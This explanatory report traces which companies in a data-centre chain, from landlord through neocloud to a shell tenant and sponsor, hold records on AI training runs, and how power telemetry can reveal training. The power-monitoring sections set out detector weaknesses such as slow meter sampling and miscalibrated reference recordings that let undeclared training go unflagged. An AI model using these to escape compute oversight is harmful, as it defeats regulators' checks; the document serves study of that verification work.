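# What colocation hosts, bare-metal lessors and neoclouds can see of their tenants' AI workloads

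## Which companies stand between the building and the AI model?

Companies train large AI models in data centres, buildings that hold thousands of servers and supply them with power and cooling. The servers used for AI contain GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that perform many calculations at once. Some developers own the land, the building, the servers and the software that runs them. Many rent, often from a company that is itself renting, so these four things can belong to four different firms. Each firm keeps records, mostly to bill its customer and to keep the equipment working. These records could also help a regulator or an investigator work out what the machines did and for whom, but they are split among the firms, and each firm may know only the companies it deals with directly.

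### From the landlord to the sponsor

The site owner, at the bottom, owns the land and usually the building. It sells a lease and need not handle any computers. Its tenant is the colocation host, which supplies space, power, cooling and physical security for servers it does not own. Core Scientific, a former bitcoin-mining company that is now one such host, states in its *Annual Report on Form 10-K*, filed with the US securities regulator, that customers "deploy and manage their own hardware" and keep control of their software and data.

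Hosts sell space wholesale or retail. A retail customer takes a few racks or a locked cage in a shared room, while a wholesale customer takes a whole hall or building. Core Scientific, which is mainly a wholesale host, says wholesale contracts often run for ten years or more and cover anything from several megawatts to hundreds of megawatts for one customer. Large AI clusters are almost all in wholesale space, where a hall's electricity meter covers only one tenant. In a retail room, the host must meter each rack to tell its customers apart.

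The next layer is the company that owns the servers. It can use them itself, or rent them out either as bare metal or as a managed service. A bare-metal lessor hands over whole physical machines and leaves the operating system to the customer. It normally keeps access to the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer inside each server that lets the owner check the machine's health or restart it without using the operating system. In a managed rental, the provider also runs the cluster. Its control plane, the software that allocates, starts, stops and monitors machines, receives the customer's jobs and places them on suitable servers.

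Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in GPUs, which they usually offer as a managed rental. Fortune (2026) describes them as companies that build and run AI data centres and compete with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The best-known is CoreWeave, which had $104.2 billion in signed but unbilled contracts in mid-2026. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* describes its product as running "from silicon and infrastructure to orchestration, tooling, and application-layer services", where orchestration means automatically assigning jobs to machines. Many neoclouds also rent bare metal to customers who ask for it, so what a neocloud can observe depends on which service the customer bought.

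Three more parties may stand above the neocloud. A sub-lessee rents capacity and passes it on, sometimes openly as a reseller and sometimes as a company that exists only to sign the contract. The end user is the organisation whose staff write the code and start the jobs. The sponsor directs the run and pays for it. A laboratory that trains a model for itself is both end user and sponsor. The two are separate when a parent company funds a subsidiary's work, when a client hires a contractor to train a model, or when a sponsor uses another organisation as a front.

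One firm can also fill several layers. The Texas Comptroller of Public Accounts, the state's tax authority, publishes *Data Centers in Texas*, an online register that lists the owner, occupant and operator of each data centre that qualifies for a tax exemption. At several sites in San Antonio, Microsoft is all three. At Barber Lake, the owner is a subsidiary of Cipher, another bitcoin miner, the operator is a unit of the neocloud Fluidstack, and the occupant is Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anyone can therefore use the register to trace the chain from that building to the AI company. But the listed occupant is not always identifiable as an AI developer. Eight entries for a campus in Abilene list a unit of Oracle as the occupant, and since Oracle sells cloud computing, the AI developer may be a customer that the register doesn't name. At five or more other sites, the occupant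 is Paile LLC, for which the register lists no parent company.

### A real chain: Denton, Texas

Core Scientific's campus in Denton, a city north of Dallas, shows how far public documents will take a patient reader.

The bottom layer is split between the City of Denton, which owns the land, and Core Scientific, which owns the building. A Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation record for a small guard station at the site lists the city as owner, although the same form describes the project as standing on private land. Baxtel's *Core Scientific*, an entry in a commercial directory of data centres, lists Core Scientific as the building's owner. In November 2024, the city council extended Core Scientific's lease to 78 acres and amended its agreement to buy power from Denton Municipal Electric, the city's own utility (KERA News, 2024). The city therefore also meters the site's electricity,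 which most landlords do not do.

The announcements of the 2024 deal did not name the next party. The American Public Power Association, a trade body for city-owned utilities, wrote that "Core Scientific's hosted tenant" would bring in AI hardware as part of a $6.1 billion expansion. Core Scientific's own press release referred to "high-performance compute customers". Its annual report for 2025 names CoreWeave, because securities law makes a company warn investors when it depends heavily on one buyer. CoreWeave accounted for 100% of Core Scientific's colocation revenue and had leased about 590 megawatts across Core Scientific's sites. The same report describes the Texas sites as leased, but its list of properties does not name the landlords. The report also mentions capacity delivered to "our current end customer". This must mean CoreWeave, the only colocation customer, but the phrase could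 mislead a reader because CoreWeave has customers of its own.

The Texas register is consistent with this account. For the Denton site, it lists a CoreWeave subsidiary, Coreweave Compute Acquisition Co V LLC, as occupant and both Core Scientific and CoreWeave as operators, but the owner column is empty. The operators at another Texas site include a unit named Coreweave Financing DDTL V-V. DDTL usually stands for delayed-draw term loan, a form of corporate borrowing. The names suggest that CoreWeave divides its hardware among subsidiaries, some of which exist to borrow money. An investigator who starts from the name on a lease or delivery note may first have to find the parent company.

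CoreWeave reported in a securities filing, reproduced in *Wiki/Primary documents*, that OpenAI had committed in March 2025 to pay it up to about $11.9 billion through October 2030. It named Microsoft and Meta as other significant customers. Fortune (2025) added the French start-up Poolside. On a call recorded in MarketBeat's *CoreWeave Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, chief executive Michael Intrator announced Anthropic as a new customer and described clients in finance as "technology-driven firms". These disclosures cover CoreWeave as a whole and don't show which customers use which building.

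The evidence that OpenAI uses the Denton building is weaker than the evidence for the earlier links, because it depends on journalism rather than filings and official registers. Energy Central's *CoreWeave data center to double Texas city's power needs*, a summary of a Bloomberg report, describes the Denton expansion as serving OpenAI's workloads. *CoreWeave Denton TX* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centres through satellite images and company disclosures, lists the user as "OpenAI (likely)". Its sources include a *Wall Street Journal* report of plans to rent the site to OpenAI. The word "workloads" covers any computing job, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI trains models in Denton or answers users' questions from there.

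Two events show how easily such a chain can change. In July 2025 CoreWeave agreed to buy its host, Core Scientific, but Core Scientific's shareholders voted the deal down that October. The deal would have given one company both the building's door logs and the job logs of the machines inside. Then in July 2026 Core Scientific (2026) announced 15-year agreements with the chip designer AMD for about 530 megawatts at five sites. Colocation is now a large business for the host. NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026) reports that it was billing for 485 megawatts in the third quarter. While CoreWeave was the only colocation customer, readers could tell that any unnamed "customer" in the host's statements was CoreWeave. They will no longer be able to assume this as AMD's sites come into use.

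### Three questions and three kinds of information

The Denton documents identify the company that rents the halls and make it probable that OpenAI uses the GPUs, but they do not establish what OpenAI uses them for. Who rents the space, who uses the GPUs and what they are used for are separate matters at any data centre, so it helps to ask separately whether a training run happened there, which tenant ran it and who sponsored it.

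Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. A power reading might indicate that a training run is very likely without identifying who is running it, while a signed contract can identify a tenant who never switched the machines on. "Tenant" also means a different party at each layer. Core Scientific's tenant is CoreWeave, and CoreWeave's tenant is whoever rents the GPUs. Two honest companies in the same chain can therefore give different answers when asked whose run it was. The sponsor is even harder to identify, because the party that pays may have no contract with any company that operates equipment.

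The information operators hold falls into three kinds. Content is the work itself, including the code, the training data and the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts to produce the finished model. Metadata is information about the work, such as which account started a job, when, on how many machines and for how long. Telemetry is what the hardware reports about itself, such as power draw, temperature and utilisation (the share of time a chip is busy). Customers will find it hard to avoid producing telemetry, but it contains no names. Metadata includes account names, though unless somebody checked them, these are only what customers entered at registration.

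Much of the case for relying on operators for evidence about their tenants' AI workloads comes from *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that firms that supply computing power could act as intermediaries between AI developers and governments, much as banks do in policing money laundering. According to the paper, such a firm has at least billing information and basic technical data on how its hardware is used. From these it could probably tell training from inference and work out how much computing a customer consumed. It could not verify details such as what data went into a model without access to the customer's code and data.

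This is a plausible account of a company that owns the building, runs the machines and bills the developer, and Heim and colleagues say they mean firms that "own and operate data centers". No such firm exists at Denton. The host has the building, the neocloud has the GPUs and the customer accounts, and the city has the land and sells the power. The information they describe may all be there, but somebody would have to collect it from several companies, and some of them may have no right to pass it on.

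Their claim also depends on the difference between training and inference, the two main kinds of AI work. In training, the developer feeds a model large amounts of data and adjusts its weights after each batch. Thousands of GPUs work on one job for weeks. They exchange results at every step, so they tend to speed up and pause together, and they periodically save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, in case of failure. In inference, the weights stay fixed and the model answers requests. Each request occupies a small group of GPUs for a short time, and the load follows users' habits, with busy afternoons and quiet nights. CoreWeave's chief executive, Intrator, describes the commercial difference in *Letter to Shareholders*: "If training builds models, inference drives the economic returns." The two kinds of work now overlap more than they did. In reinforcement learning, now a large part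 of training, a model produces many answers and the developer adjusts it according to their scores, so much of this training consists of inference. A data centre can also do both kinds of work in the same week.

### An invented example

A hypothetical example will help compare what the different companies know. Suppose a hall has 10 megawatts of computing load, excluding cooling, which is modest by 2026 standards. Epoch AI estimates that Denton has a capacity of 262 megawatts, computing power equal to 253,000 H100s (the H100 is a 2022 Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick) and a capital cost of $9.9 billion. In the same proportions, the hypothetical hall would have the computing power of about 9,700 H100s and a capital cost of around $380 million.

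The number of actual chips is lower, because newer GPUs each do the work of several H100s. Quartr's *Core Scientific (CORZ) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026) reports that about 185 megawatts of the host's capacity supported more than 65,000 customer GPUs, which scales to about 3,500 for 10 megawatts. At 100 kilowatts per rack, which Core Scientific describes as increasingly common, 10 megawatts of equipment fills about 100 racks. The GPU figure also shows that a host can know roughly how many GPUs its tenants have installed.

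The host leases the hall for ten years to a lessor, which owns the servers. The lessor rents all of them as bare metal to a neocloud. The neocloud installs its own control plane and rents the whole cluster for 60 days to a shell company, which has a registration and a bank account but no staff or business of its own. Engineers at an AI laboratory log in through accounts in the shell company's name and train one large model. A sponsor provides the money, and it also gave the laboratory its instructions and will receive the model's weights.

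If the load stays at 10 megawatts throughout, the run uses 14,400 megawatt-hours of electricity. By Epoch AI's figures, the chips could perform at most about 10²⁶ operations in that time at 8-bit precision. Real training falls well short of that maximum, and at one third of it the run would total roughly 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

In this case, the facts are given in advance. A training run took place. The neocloud's tenant was the shell company, the laboratory was the end user, and the sponsor was a party not named in any of the operators' contracts. The host's ten-year contract does not mention the neocloud, and the run took up two months of that term.

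The table shows which records the company at each layer would normally hold, in this example and in similar arrangements. "None" means the company has no ordinary business reason to keep the record.

| Layer | Contracts and payments | Door logs | Power readings | Hardware telemetry | Network records | Job logs and content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site owner | Lease with the host | None, or the outer gate only | None, unless it also supplies the power | None | None | None |
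| Colocation host | Contract with the hardware owner | Building and halls | Site and halls, often single racks | None | Cable connections into the hall | None |
| Bare-metal lessor | Contracts with the host and with the renter of the servers | Its own technicians' visits | Single servers, through the BMC | Server health, through the BMC | Traffic through switches it runs | None |
| Neocloud with managed service | Contracts with its supplier and with the account holder | None, unless it services the hardware | Servers and GPUs | GPU activity and faults | Traffic inside and out of the cluster | Job logs; customer files on its storage |
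| Sub-lessee or shell company | Contract with the neocloud; agreement with the end user | None | None | Whatever the customer dashboard displays | None | Account records; no content if it only signs |
| End user | Agreement with the sub-lessee or the sponsor | None | Readings available from inside the servers | GPU activity during its own jobs | Its own connections | Full job logs, code, data and weights |
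| Sponsor | Payments and instructions to the end user | None | None | None | None | Progress reports and, often, the finished weights |

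## What does a colocation host see inside its building?

A colocation host controls the building that people, equipment and cables must enter to reach its tenants' servers, but it doesn't need to log in to the servers themselves. Its records therefore mostly describe visits, deliveries, racks and wiring. Three published documents describe these records in detail: Equinix's *Platform Security*, Global Switch's *Customer Services Handbook* (2024) for its Amsterdam site, and Switch's *Acceptable Use Policy*. Equinix operates in more than 35 countries, Global Switch in Europe and Asia-Pacific, and Switch in the United States. The rules in these documents mostly concern buildings that many tenants share, where a host has the most reason to identify people and keep track of them. A tenant with a hall to itself, as is usual for a large AI cluster, may take over some of this record-keeping.

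### Doors and cameras

The tenant decides who may enter. At Equinix, an administrator at the tenant company uses an online portal to give named people access to a building or a single cage. At the door, visitors show government-issued identification to the host's security officer, and they need at least two proofs of identity, such as a hand scan and a proximity card, to get inside. Card readers record people's movements through the building. A Global Switch tenant can order a report showing when and where people used each card, or which cards opened a particular area.

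These logs show who could have touched the machines and when. Several weeks of daily visits by installers, followed by almost none, would suggest that a cluster had gone into service. The logs can't show when a training run started, because engineers start jobs over the network and may never visit the building.

Equinix's *Privacy Statement* (2025) lists the data the host collects about visitors to its data centres: name, "business association", job title, telephone number, email address, photograph and biometric data such as a hand scan. Tenants hold some of the same information because they draw up the access list. At Equinix's xScale sites, which serve very large customers, a partner company shares legal responsibility for the data. Equinix sets no fixed retention period for visitor data and promises only to delete it when it is no longer needed for the company's purposes or required by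 law. Its security rules set a 90-day minimum for keeping logs of its own computer systems, but this does not cover door records.

Hosts are more precise about video. Global Switch typically keeps recordings for 31 days, and a data sheet for one Equinix site lists 30 days. Global Switch's cameras cover the perimeter, the entrances, shared areas and the meet-me rooms, where tenants' cables join those of telecoms carriers. Cameras elsewhere are an optional extra. Some tenants ask to install their own cameras, in which case the tenant has the footage. Equinix's *Can I deploy my own CCTV security equipment or biometric reader* warns that these tenants take on legal duties for the personal data of Equinix's staff.

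A month of footage covers only part of a large training run. In the invented example of a 60-day run, the host would have lost roughly the first half of the run's footage by the final day, and footage of the servers' arrival long before that. An investigator who wants video has to ask for it during the run or within weeks of its end.

### Deliveries and rack plans

Equinix refuses shipments that nobody has booked. Global Switch's booking form has fields for the number of items, their combined weight and size, the courier, and the name and company of both sender and recipient. For a hall of about 100 racks, a few months of these forms would show roughly how large the cluster was. If the sender was a server manufacturer, they would also suggest the type of hardware. An investigator can check the host's forms against the sender's, courier's and tenant's own records.

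Hosts also record equipment that leaves the building. Global Switch requires a request for any equipment over five kilograms. Equinix asks tenants to list removed equipment on a service ticket, but a tenant can authorise particular people to take hardware out without one. Other hosts take no part in freight. Switch, for example, makes the tenant solely responsible for shipping and unloading its equipment, and will not act as the importer.

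Tax rules can give a host a much better inventory of its tenants' equipment than it gets from seeing deliveries at its loading dock. Tenants at Switch's campus in Georgia who claim the state's sales-tax exemption must send Switch a yearly report of every exempt equipment purchase, with invoices if Switch asks. The report would cover GPUs, but it would identify only the company that bought them.

The rack plan shows which tenant occupies which hall, cage or rack. The host needs this plan to allocate power and cooling, so it has to be kept current throughout the tenancy. Global Switch requires a permit to install racks even in a suite that one tenant has to itself. The tenant will normally have its own, more detailed plan of what is in each rack. The host's plan may name only its direct customer, even if that customer resells the space. Equinix refers to "reseller spaces" in its buildings,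 so it knows that some tenants do this. It bans name signs in those spaces and photography throughout the building, partly to keep its customers anonymous, so other tenants walking past would learn little.

### Work inside the racks

Many tenants have no staff nearby and pay the host's technicians to do small jobs, a service called remote hands. A Global Switch ticket lists the tenant's company name, a contact person, the rack number, the type or name of the equipment, and the work required. The jobs range from restarting a server and swapping storage media to installing components and typing commands at a console. Colt Data Centre Services' *Value Added Services* adds receiving goods, taking inventory and accompanying visitors. Equinix's *Submit a Smart Hands Order* lists cable tests and a trial service in which a technician carries out tasks on the tenant's laptop during a video call.

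Tickets can show what equipment a tenant has, when it expanded and how often parts fail. Frequent failures would suggest heavy use, but they would not show whether the tenant was training models or running inference. The tenant has the same tickets in its portal account. Equinix and Global Switch both let tenants look up past requests, so tickets are probably kept much longer than video.

For riskier work, such as installing racks or laying cable under the floor, Global Switch issues a permit. The application describes the job, gives its start and end dates, and lists every worker's full name, company, telephone number, email address and role. The tenant has a copy, and Global Switch emails its approval to everyone named. Permit applications show which companies sent people to work on a cluster more systematically than any other physical record.

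### Cables

A cross-connect is a cable that the host installs between a tenant's space and a carrier or another tenant. The order specifies both ends, the type of cable and the quantity. When another company owns the far end, Global Switch asks for that company's authorisation, so both companies should have a record of the link. The host charges an annual fee for each cable, so it has reason to keep the order at least while the cable is in use. Switch reserves the right to refuse connections to carriers that have no agreement with it and to remove cables it has not authorised.

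From these orders, a host knows which networks its tenant can reach and roughly how much capacity the tenant has bought, but not how much of that capacity it uses. A tenant with high-capacity links to another data centre might be spreading one training run across the two sites, but it might equally be backing up data.

### What the host can't see

An ordinary colocation host cannot see a tenant's operating systems, job logs, or the contents of its disks and traffic. Switch states that it "does not have logical access to Customer systems or data", which means that it cannot log in. Equinix similarly says it has no way of knowing what data customers send over Fabric, its service for connecting them to cloud providers, and no mechanism for monitoring that data. The host does supply the electricity, and its power readings are better evidence of computing activity than anything its guards or cameras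 record.

These limits are partly contractual. A technician who types commands at a tenant's console can read the screen, and the disks sit in the host's building. But Global Switch's terms prohibit any access to personal data during remote-hands work, and Switch and its tenants promise each other not to seek or grant access without written consent. Even where a technician could have looked, the host will probably have no record that an investigator could request.

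The host learns more when it also supplies internet transit, which carries the tenant's traffic to the rest of the internet. It can then measure the traffic's volume, timing and direction and see the addresses at both ends, although encryption usually hides the content. A Dutch case shows what such a supplier may retain. In May 2026 investigators arrested two men and seized more than 800 servers from premises that included two data centres. They suspected that the men's companies had served an internet provider under EU sanctions (KrebsOnSecurity (2026)). One of the companies, MIRhosting, supplied the connectivity, and its founder denies evading sanctions or supporting cybercrime.

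In June, MIRhosting published a review of its network data from October and November 2025, according to The Next Web's *Dutch police seized 800 servers used by Russian hackers to attack Europe*. The company counted 4,468 anomalies that looked like denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic, and said all of them were incoming. Nobody has independently verified the review, but the company had evidently kept at least summary traffic data for six months or more.

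Transit records would be less useful for identifying a training run, because in a single-site run the GPUs' constant exchange of results never leaves the hall. The traffic that enters or leaves includes training data, copies of the model and the engineers' logins. The logins could matter a good deal, because they may come from an address that belongs to the laboratory's office.

A host that also manages the servers has a bare-metal lessor's or neocloud's records as well as its own. If a tenant takes a whole building and runs the doors, cameras and loading dock itself, the host may keep only the outer gate log, records of visits to the plant rooms its staff maintain, and power meter readings. The tenant's logs may be as detailed as the host's would have been, but an investigator would have to request them from the tenant, which could be the company under investigation.

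### Police seizures

When police seize servers from a shared building, they have to decide which machines belong to the suspect. Two FBI operations in the United States show why a host's records may not be enough to identify them.

At 1:15 a.m. on 21 June 2011, FBI agents raided a data centre in Reston, Virginia, where DigitalOne, a small Swiss hosting company, leased space. *F.B.I. Seizes Web Servers, Knocking Sites Offline* (Kopytoff, 2011) reported the company's account. DigitalOne had no staff on site and learned of the raid from the data centre's operator three hours after it began. Its chief executive said the company had supplied everything the FBI needed to find the servers behind one internet address. The agents took whole enclosures, perhaps because they thought each enclosure was a single server. The chief executive also told a client that the seized equipment possibly included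 the client's server, but "we cannot check it".

DigitalOne first said three enclosures were missing. It later told Marco Arment, whose reading service Instapaper rented one of the servers, that agents had taken one enclosure of 16 servers and left his hard drives behind in another (Daring Fireball's *The FBI Confiscated an Instapaper Server in an Unrelated Raid* (2011)). The chief executive said at least 120 companies lost their websites, and most of DigitalOne's customers were "sub-providers" with hundreds or thousands of customers of their own (the Los Angeles Times' *FBI raid of DigitalOne Web hosting firm knocks out sites* (2011)).

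On this account, DigitalOne, the tenant, was the company that could match an address to a server, and the sub-providers would have known whose websites ran on it. The building's operator could lead agents to DigitalOne's racks, but nothing suggests that it could have told DigitalOne's customers apart.

In the earlier case, in Dallas, the FBI searched a data centre run by Core IP Networks on 2 April 2009, three weeks after searching one run by a related company, Crydon. The FBI was investigating claims that companies in Crydon's data centre had defrauded AT&T and Verizon. The owners told Data Center Knowledge, a trade publication, that agents had taken all the equipment at both sites, affecting about 50 customers at Core IP and more than 300 at Crydon. An FBI spokesman said the machines were interconnected, so evidence about company A might be on equipment belonging to company B, C or D.

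One Core IP customer, the car-dealer services firm Liquid Motors, asked a court to order the return of its servers. *Company Caught in Texas Data Center Raid Loses Suit Against FBI* (Zetter, 2009) reported that the judge refused. The lead agent had said that Liquid Motors was not under investigation, but that others might have used its equipment for fraud. Even a perfect rack plan would not have resolved this concern, because it would have shown which servers belonged to Liquid Motors but not whether anyone else had used them.

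The agents also had reason to distrust the host. A jury convicted Core IP's operator, Matthew Simpson, of conspiracy in 2011. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants Convicted in Massive Cybercrime Conspiracy* (2011), the group hid behind shell companies and false addresses, and paid people, some of them homeless, to pose as directors. Its victims included the landlord of the building that housed Core IP. On appeal, in *United States of America v. Matthew Norman Simpson*, Judge Graves (2014) upheld the conspiracy conviction and another for destroying evidence, but reversed one for registering a false domain name. The evidence was Simpson's messages to Crydon's owner, which he deleted after hearing of the earlier searches. If a host is involved in a crime, an investigator needs copies of its records from somebody else.

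Some seizures are much narrower. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch authorities allegedly seize VPN server without a warrant* reports that, according to the Canadian privacy company Windscribe, Dutch authorities took a single server from its cabinet. Windscribe said it kept working data only in memory, so the drives held nothing but a standard operating system. Finding the right machine therefore doesn't guarantee finding evidence of what it did.

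Machines in AI clusters should be easier to match to customers than the web servers in these cases. When Dutch police seized about 250 physical servers in November 2025, thousands of virtual servers went offline with them (Privacy Web's *Duizenden servers in beslaggenomen in omvangrijk cybercrime onderzoek*). A large training run normally has whole machines, and often whole racks, to itself. But a neocloud can reassign those racks to a new customer through its control plane, without moving any equipment or telling the host.

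### Which records point past the tenant?

A cross-connect order is probably the strongest physical lead to an end user if the far end of the cable belongs to that user, because a second company has then confirmed the connection. More often the far end belongs to a carrier, and an investigator would have to ask that carrier where the circuit goes next.

Visitors' employers are a weaker lead. The host checks a visitor's name against an identity document, but the company on a visitor record or work permit may be only what the visitor or the tenant typed in. An investigator can still look up the person by name. Global Switch also requires tenants that house their own customers to put those customers' staff through its access process, so an end user's engineer should appear in the same records as a tenant's. Many of the outside companies in these logs will be server manufacturers and cabling contractors.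 An AI laboratory among them would be significant, but its engineer might have come only to inspect the space before renting it.

Shipping addresses mostly identify the hardware's owner. The sender is likely to be a manufacturer or distributor, and Global Switch wants its direct customer's name on every package, whoever will use the contents. It also accepts service requests only from direct customers, so a customer's customer must go through the company it has a contract with. A remote-hands ticket will therefore name the tenant even when somebody else is using the broken server. The user's name might still appear in a contact's email address or a machine's name.

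In the invented example, the host would have extensive records on the lessor. The neocloud would probably appear in them too, because it needs network links and may send engineers to set up the cluster. The shell company has no staff to send, and the sponsor has no reason to visit. A laboratory engineer would appear in the visitor log only if an unusual problem required a trip to the building.

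## What does electricity use reveal about the work being done?

A colocation host supplies its tenants' electricity, so it can measure how much they use without logging in to their servers. Usage rises and falls with the servers' work. From a good enough record, the host can estimate how many GPUs a tenant is running and often tell training from inference. But training and inference differ most clearly in power changes that take about a second, and hosts rarely record usage in that much detail.

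### Why training has a rhythm

The GPUs in a large training run draw a lot of power while they compute changes to the model's weights, and less while they exchange the results over the network. None of them can start the next batch until the slowest has finished, so their power draw rises and falls together across the whole cluster. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) puts the usual pace at about one cycle a second.

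Other sources give a wider range. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measured swings that repeat as often as every second or as rarely as every few tens of seconds. NASPI (2026), a North American forum on grid measurement, puts typical training cycles at one every 1 to 10 seconds (0.1 to 1 hertz). The pace depends on the model, the batch size, the hardware and how the developer divides the work. It also drifts during a run, because one overheated GPU or congested network link slows the whole job.

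The depth of the swing varies too. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models training power as falling by about 30% during the communication phase. In the invented 10-megawatt hall, the load would then drop by about 3 megawatts and recover, roughly once a second. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that power can fall from near full towards an idle level of 20–25% when much of a cluster pauses to synchronise or save a checkpoint.

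Inference has no such shared rhythm. Small groups of GPUs work separately, and the software adds and removes requests at every step, so the groups' fluctuations in power use partly cancel. If N groups fluctuate independently, the swing in their total grows with the square root of N, rather than with N as it would if they moved in step. The total for 100 independent groups therefore swings ten times as much as a single group, compared with a hundred times if they moved in step.

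Measurements on real servers fit this account. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) recorded the power use of H100 servers every 0.1 seconds while the servers trained an existing language model further (fine-tuning). They repeated the job on 2, 4, 8 and 16 servers, and the variability in power use grew in proportion to the number of servers, as expected if the servers' power use rises and falls together.

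Over hours and days the contrast reverses, because a training run holds a nearly constant average while inference follows its users' habits.

### Finding the rhythm at the building's meter

Kimpson, Baker and Graham studied whether an inspector who doesn't trust the operator could detect training from a facility's total power draw. They had no measurements from a large cluster, so they simulated a data centre in which a main job had 90% of the computing capacity and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The main job was sometimes training and sometimes inference, and a detector had to tell which from five minutes of meter readings.

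The detector is a Viterbi tracker, a method that researchers have used in sonar and in searches for gravitational waves. It cuts the readings into overlapping 16-second frames and calculates how strong each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz is in each frame. It then looks for the best path from frame to frame, one that stays on strong frequencies without jumping about. The score of a path is

V = (ΣL − ΣJ) / N

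where L is the natural logarithm of a frequency's strength relative to the median in its frame, J is the size of each jump in steps of 0.0625 hertz, and N is the number of frames. A steady training rhythm scores high, and a slowly drifting one loses only a little. The noise of inference offers no strong path to follow. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold at the score that only 1% of the inference cases exceeded.

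With that threshold, the tracker detected at least 96% of training runs whose operator made no attempt to hide them. It missed none until the drift in their pace became very large. A simpler test, which looked for a peak at one fixed frequency, detected 98% of perfectly steady runs but only 23% of those whose pace drifted moderately.

A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per window would produce about three false alarms a day at a data centre with no main training run. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the windows into a single test covering a longer period. This stricter test raised a false alarm on 3 of 2,000 simulated days without such a run.

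How well these figures apply to a real building depends on how realistic the simulation is. Its training half comes from Ko and Zhu, who say their profiles resemble published power traces and that researchers at Amazon's cloud division and Meta found them consistent with practical experience. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference half themselves and have not checked it against measurements. Better data may be slow to arrive. A participant in NASPI's discussion said very few public load profiles come from actual facilities, and *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a public dataset with readings every 0.1 seconds, covers fine-tuning and inference but not training a large model from scratch.

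The tracker would also miss some ordinary training, because its lowest frequency corresponds to a cycle of about 3.3 seconds and some measured swings are slower. An inspector could search lower frequencies by using longer frames. The simulation did not include reinforcement learning, which may be harder to recognise because a large share of it is inference.

A regular cycle in power use does not prove that the work is training. Servers that only process incoming prompts may produce one under steady demand, and so may a large batch of inference that nobody is waiting for. Chips can also add cycles themselves. On a single A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020, Kimpson and colleagues measured an oscillation of 0.31 to 0.45 hertz that came from the card's power management.

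At least one data centre has shown a regular power cycle at its grid connection. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by engineers at the Virginia utility Dominion Energy, describes power swings from a substation that feeds a data centre. The swings were noticed after a line outage and at first looked like a stability problem in the grid, but longer records showed that the load itself was cycling. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) gives the rate as about 0.40 hertz, or one cycle every 2.5 seconds.

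That is within the tracker's range, and it confirms that a cycle in a data centre's power draw can reach the grid. Cheerla and Yogarathnam attribute the cycle to the workload but do not say that the workload is training. The rate also matches the A100's power-management oscillation, although oscillations from thousands of separate cards should mostly cancel out.

### Measuring a single GPU

A sensor inside the server picks up much more detail. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one H200, a newer Nvidia chip than the H100. They recorded 930 five-second traces at 10 million readings a second. The traces covered 17 openly available language models, each during inference and three types of training, and 25 kinds of non-AI activity, including an idle GPU.

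They then trained a classifier on 30 features of the traces. It first detects whether the GPU is doing AI work, then classifies any such work as training or inference. On models that were not in its training data, it was right 97% of the time. Training was most recognisable when the GPU updated the model's weights, a step that inference lacks. Memory speed limits this step, so the chip's power dips briefly.

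The signal at a single GPU's power cable differs from the one at the building's meter. A single GPU has no other GPUs to wait for, so its signal lacks the deep swing between computing and communication. The fine detail at the cable also doesn't reach the building's meter. A GPU can change its power within microseconds, but Cheerla and Yogarathnam note that its power supply smooths this out, so changes at the facility level take around 50 milliseconds. The 97% figure therefore applies to sensors on every GPU or a sample of them, which no host has in ordinary operation. Gargiulo and Kulp also used only one card, and every training trace contained at least one complete weight update.

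Both of these studies test whether the work is training, whereas *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests whether it is the work the operator declared. The inspector first records the GPU's supply current while the GPU does the declared work. A model learns from those recordings and raises an alarm when the current later departs from them. It needs no examples of training workloads.

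Kimpson tested this on one H200 with 23.4 hours of recordings. The declared work was idling, reading prompts and generating answers. The check flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. Run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of undeclared training, with a median delay of 3 seconds. The shortest episode lasted about five seconds. The check raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But nearly all of that time was idling and less than half an hour was inference, so the false-alarm rate for a busy inference service remains uncertain.

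An alarm from this monitor means only that the work is undeclared. During non-AI work that the operator had not declared, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. The result also depends heavily on the reference recordings. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the monitor was in alarm for nearly all of the GPU's idle time, which an inspector would notice at once. A less obvious mistake was to leave idling out of the recordings used to train the model but include it in those used to set the alarm threshold. This raised the threshold so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes, with no sign that anything was wrong. Kimpson recommends running some known training from time to time to test whether the monitor still reacts.

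Reference recordings can also go out of date. In a rough check, when the recordings came from a single session, the model flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days. A cloud company that serves many models to changing numbers of users would have to record far more than Kimpson's one small model of 168 million parameters.

The detectors in these studies caught most attempts to disguise training, and disguise usually slowed the computation or made learning less efficient. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports 98.2% accuracy using once-a-second readings from the chips' own software, but a colocation host has no access to those readings.

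### What meters record and how long hosts keep it

A meter must take at least two readings per cycle to follow it. In the simulations, the tracker needed at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. It fell to 32% when readings were more frequent but each was averaged over a full second, because the high and low phases cancelled out. Meters that filter out rapid changes before taking a reading would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range of frequencies. Slower training cycles need less frequent readings, so a ten-second cycle needs one at least every five seconds.

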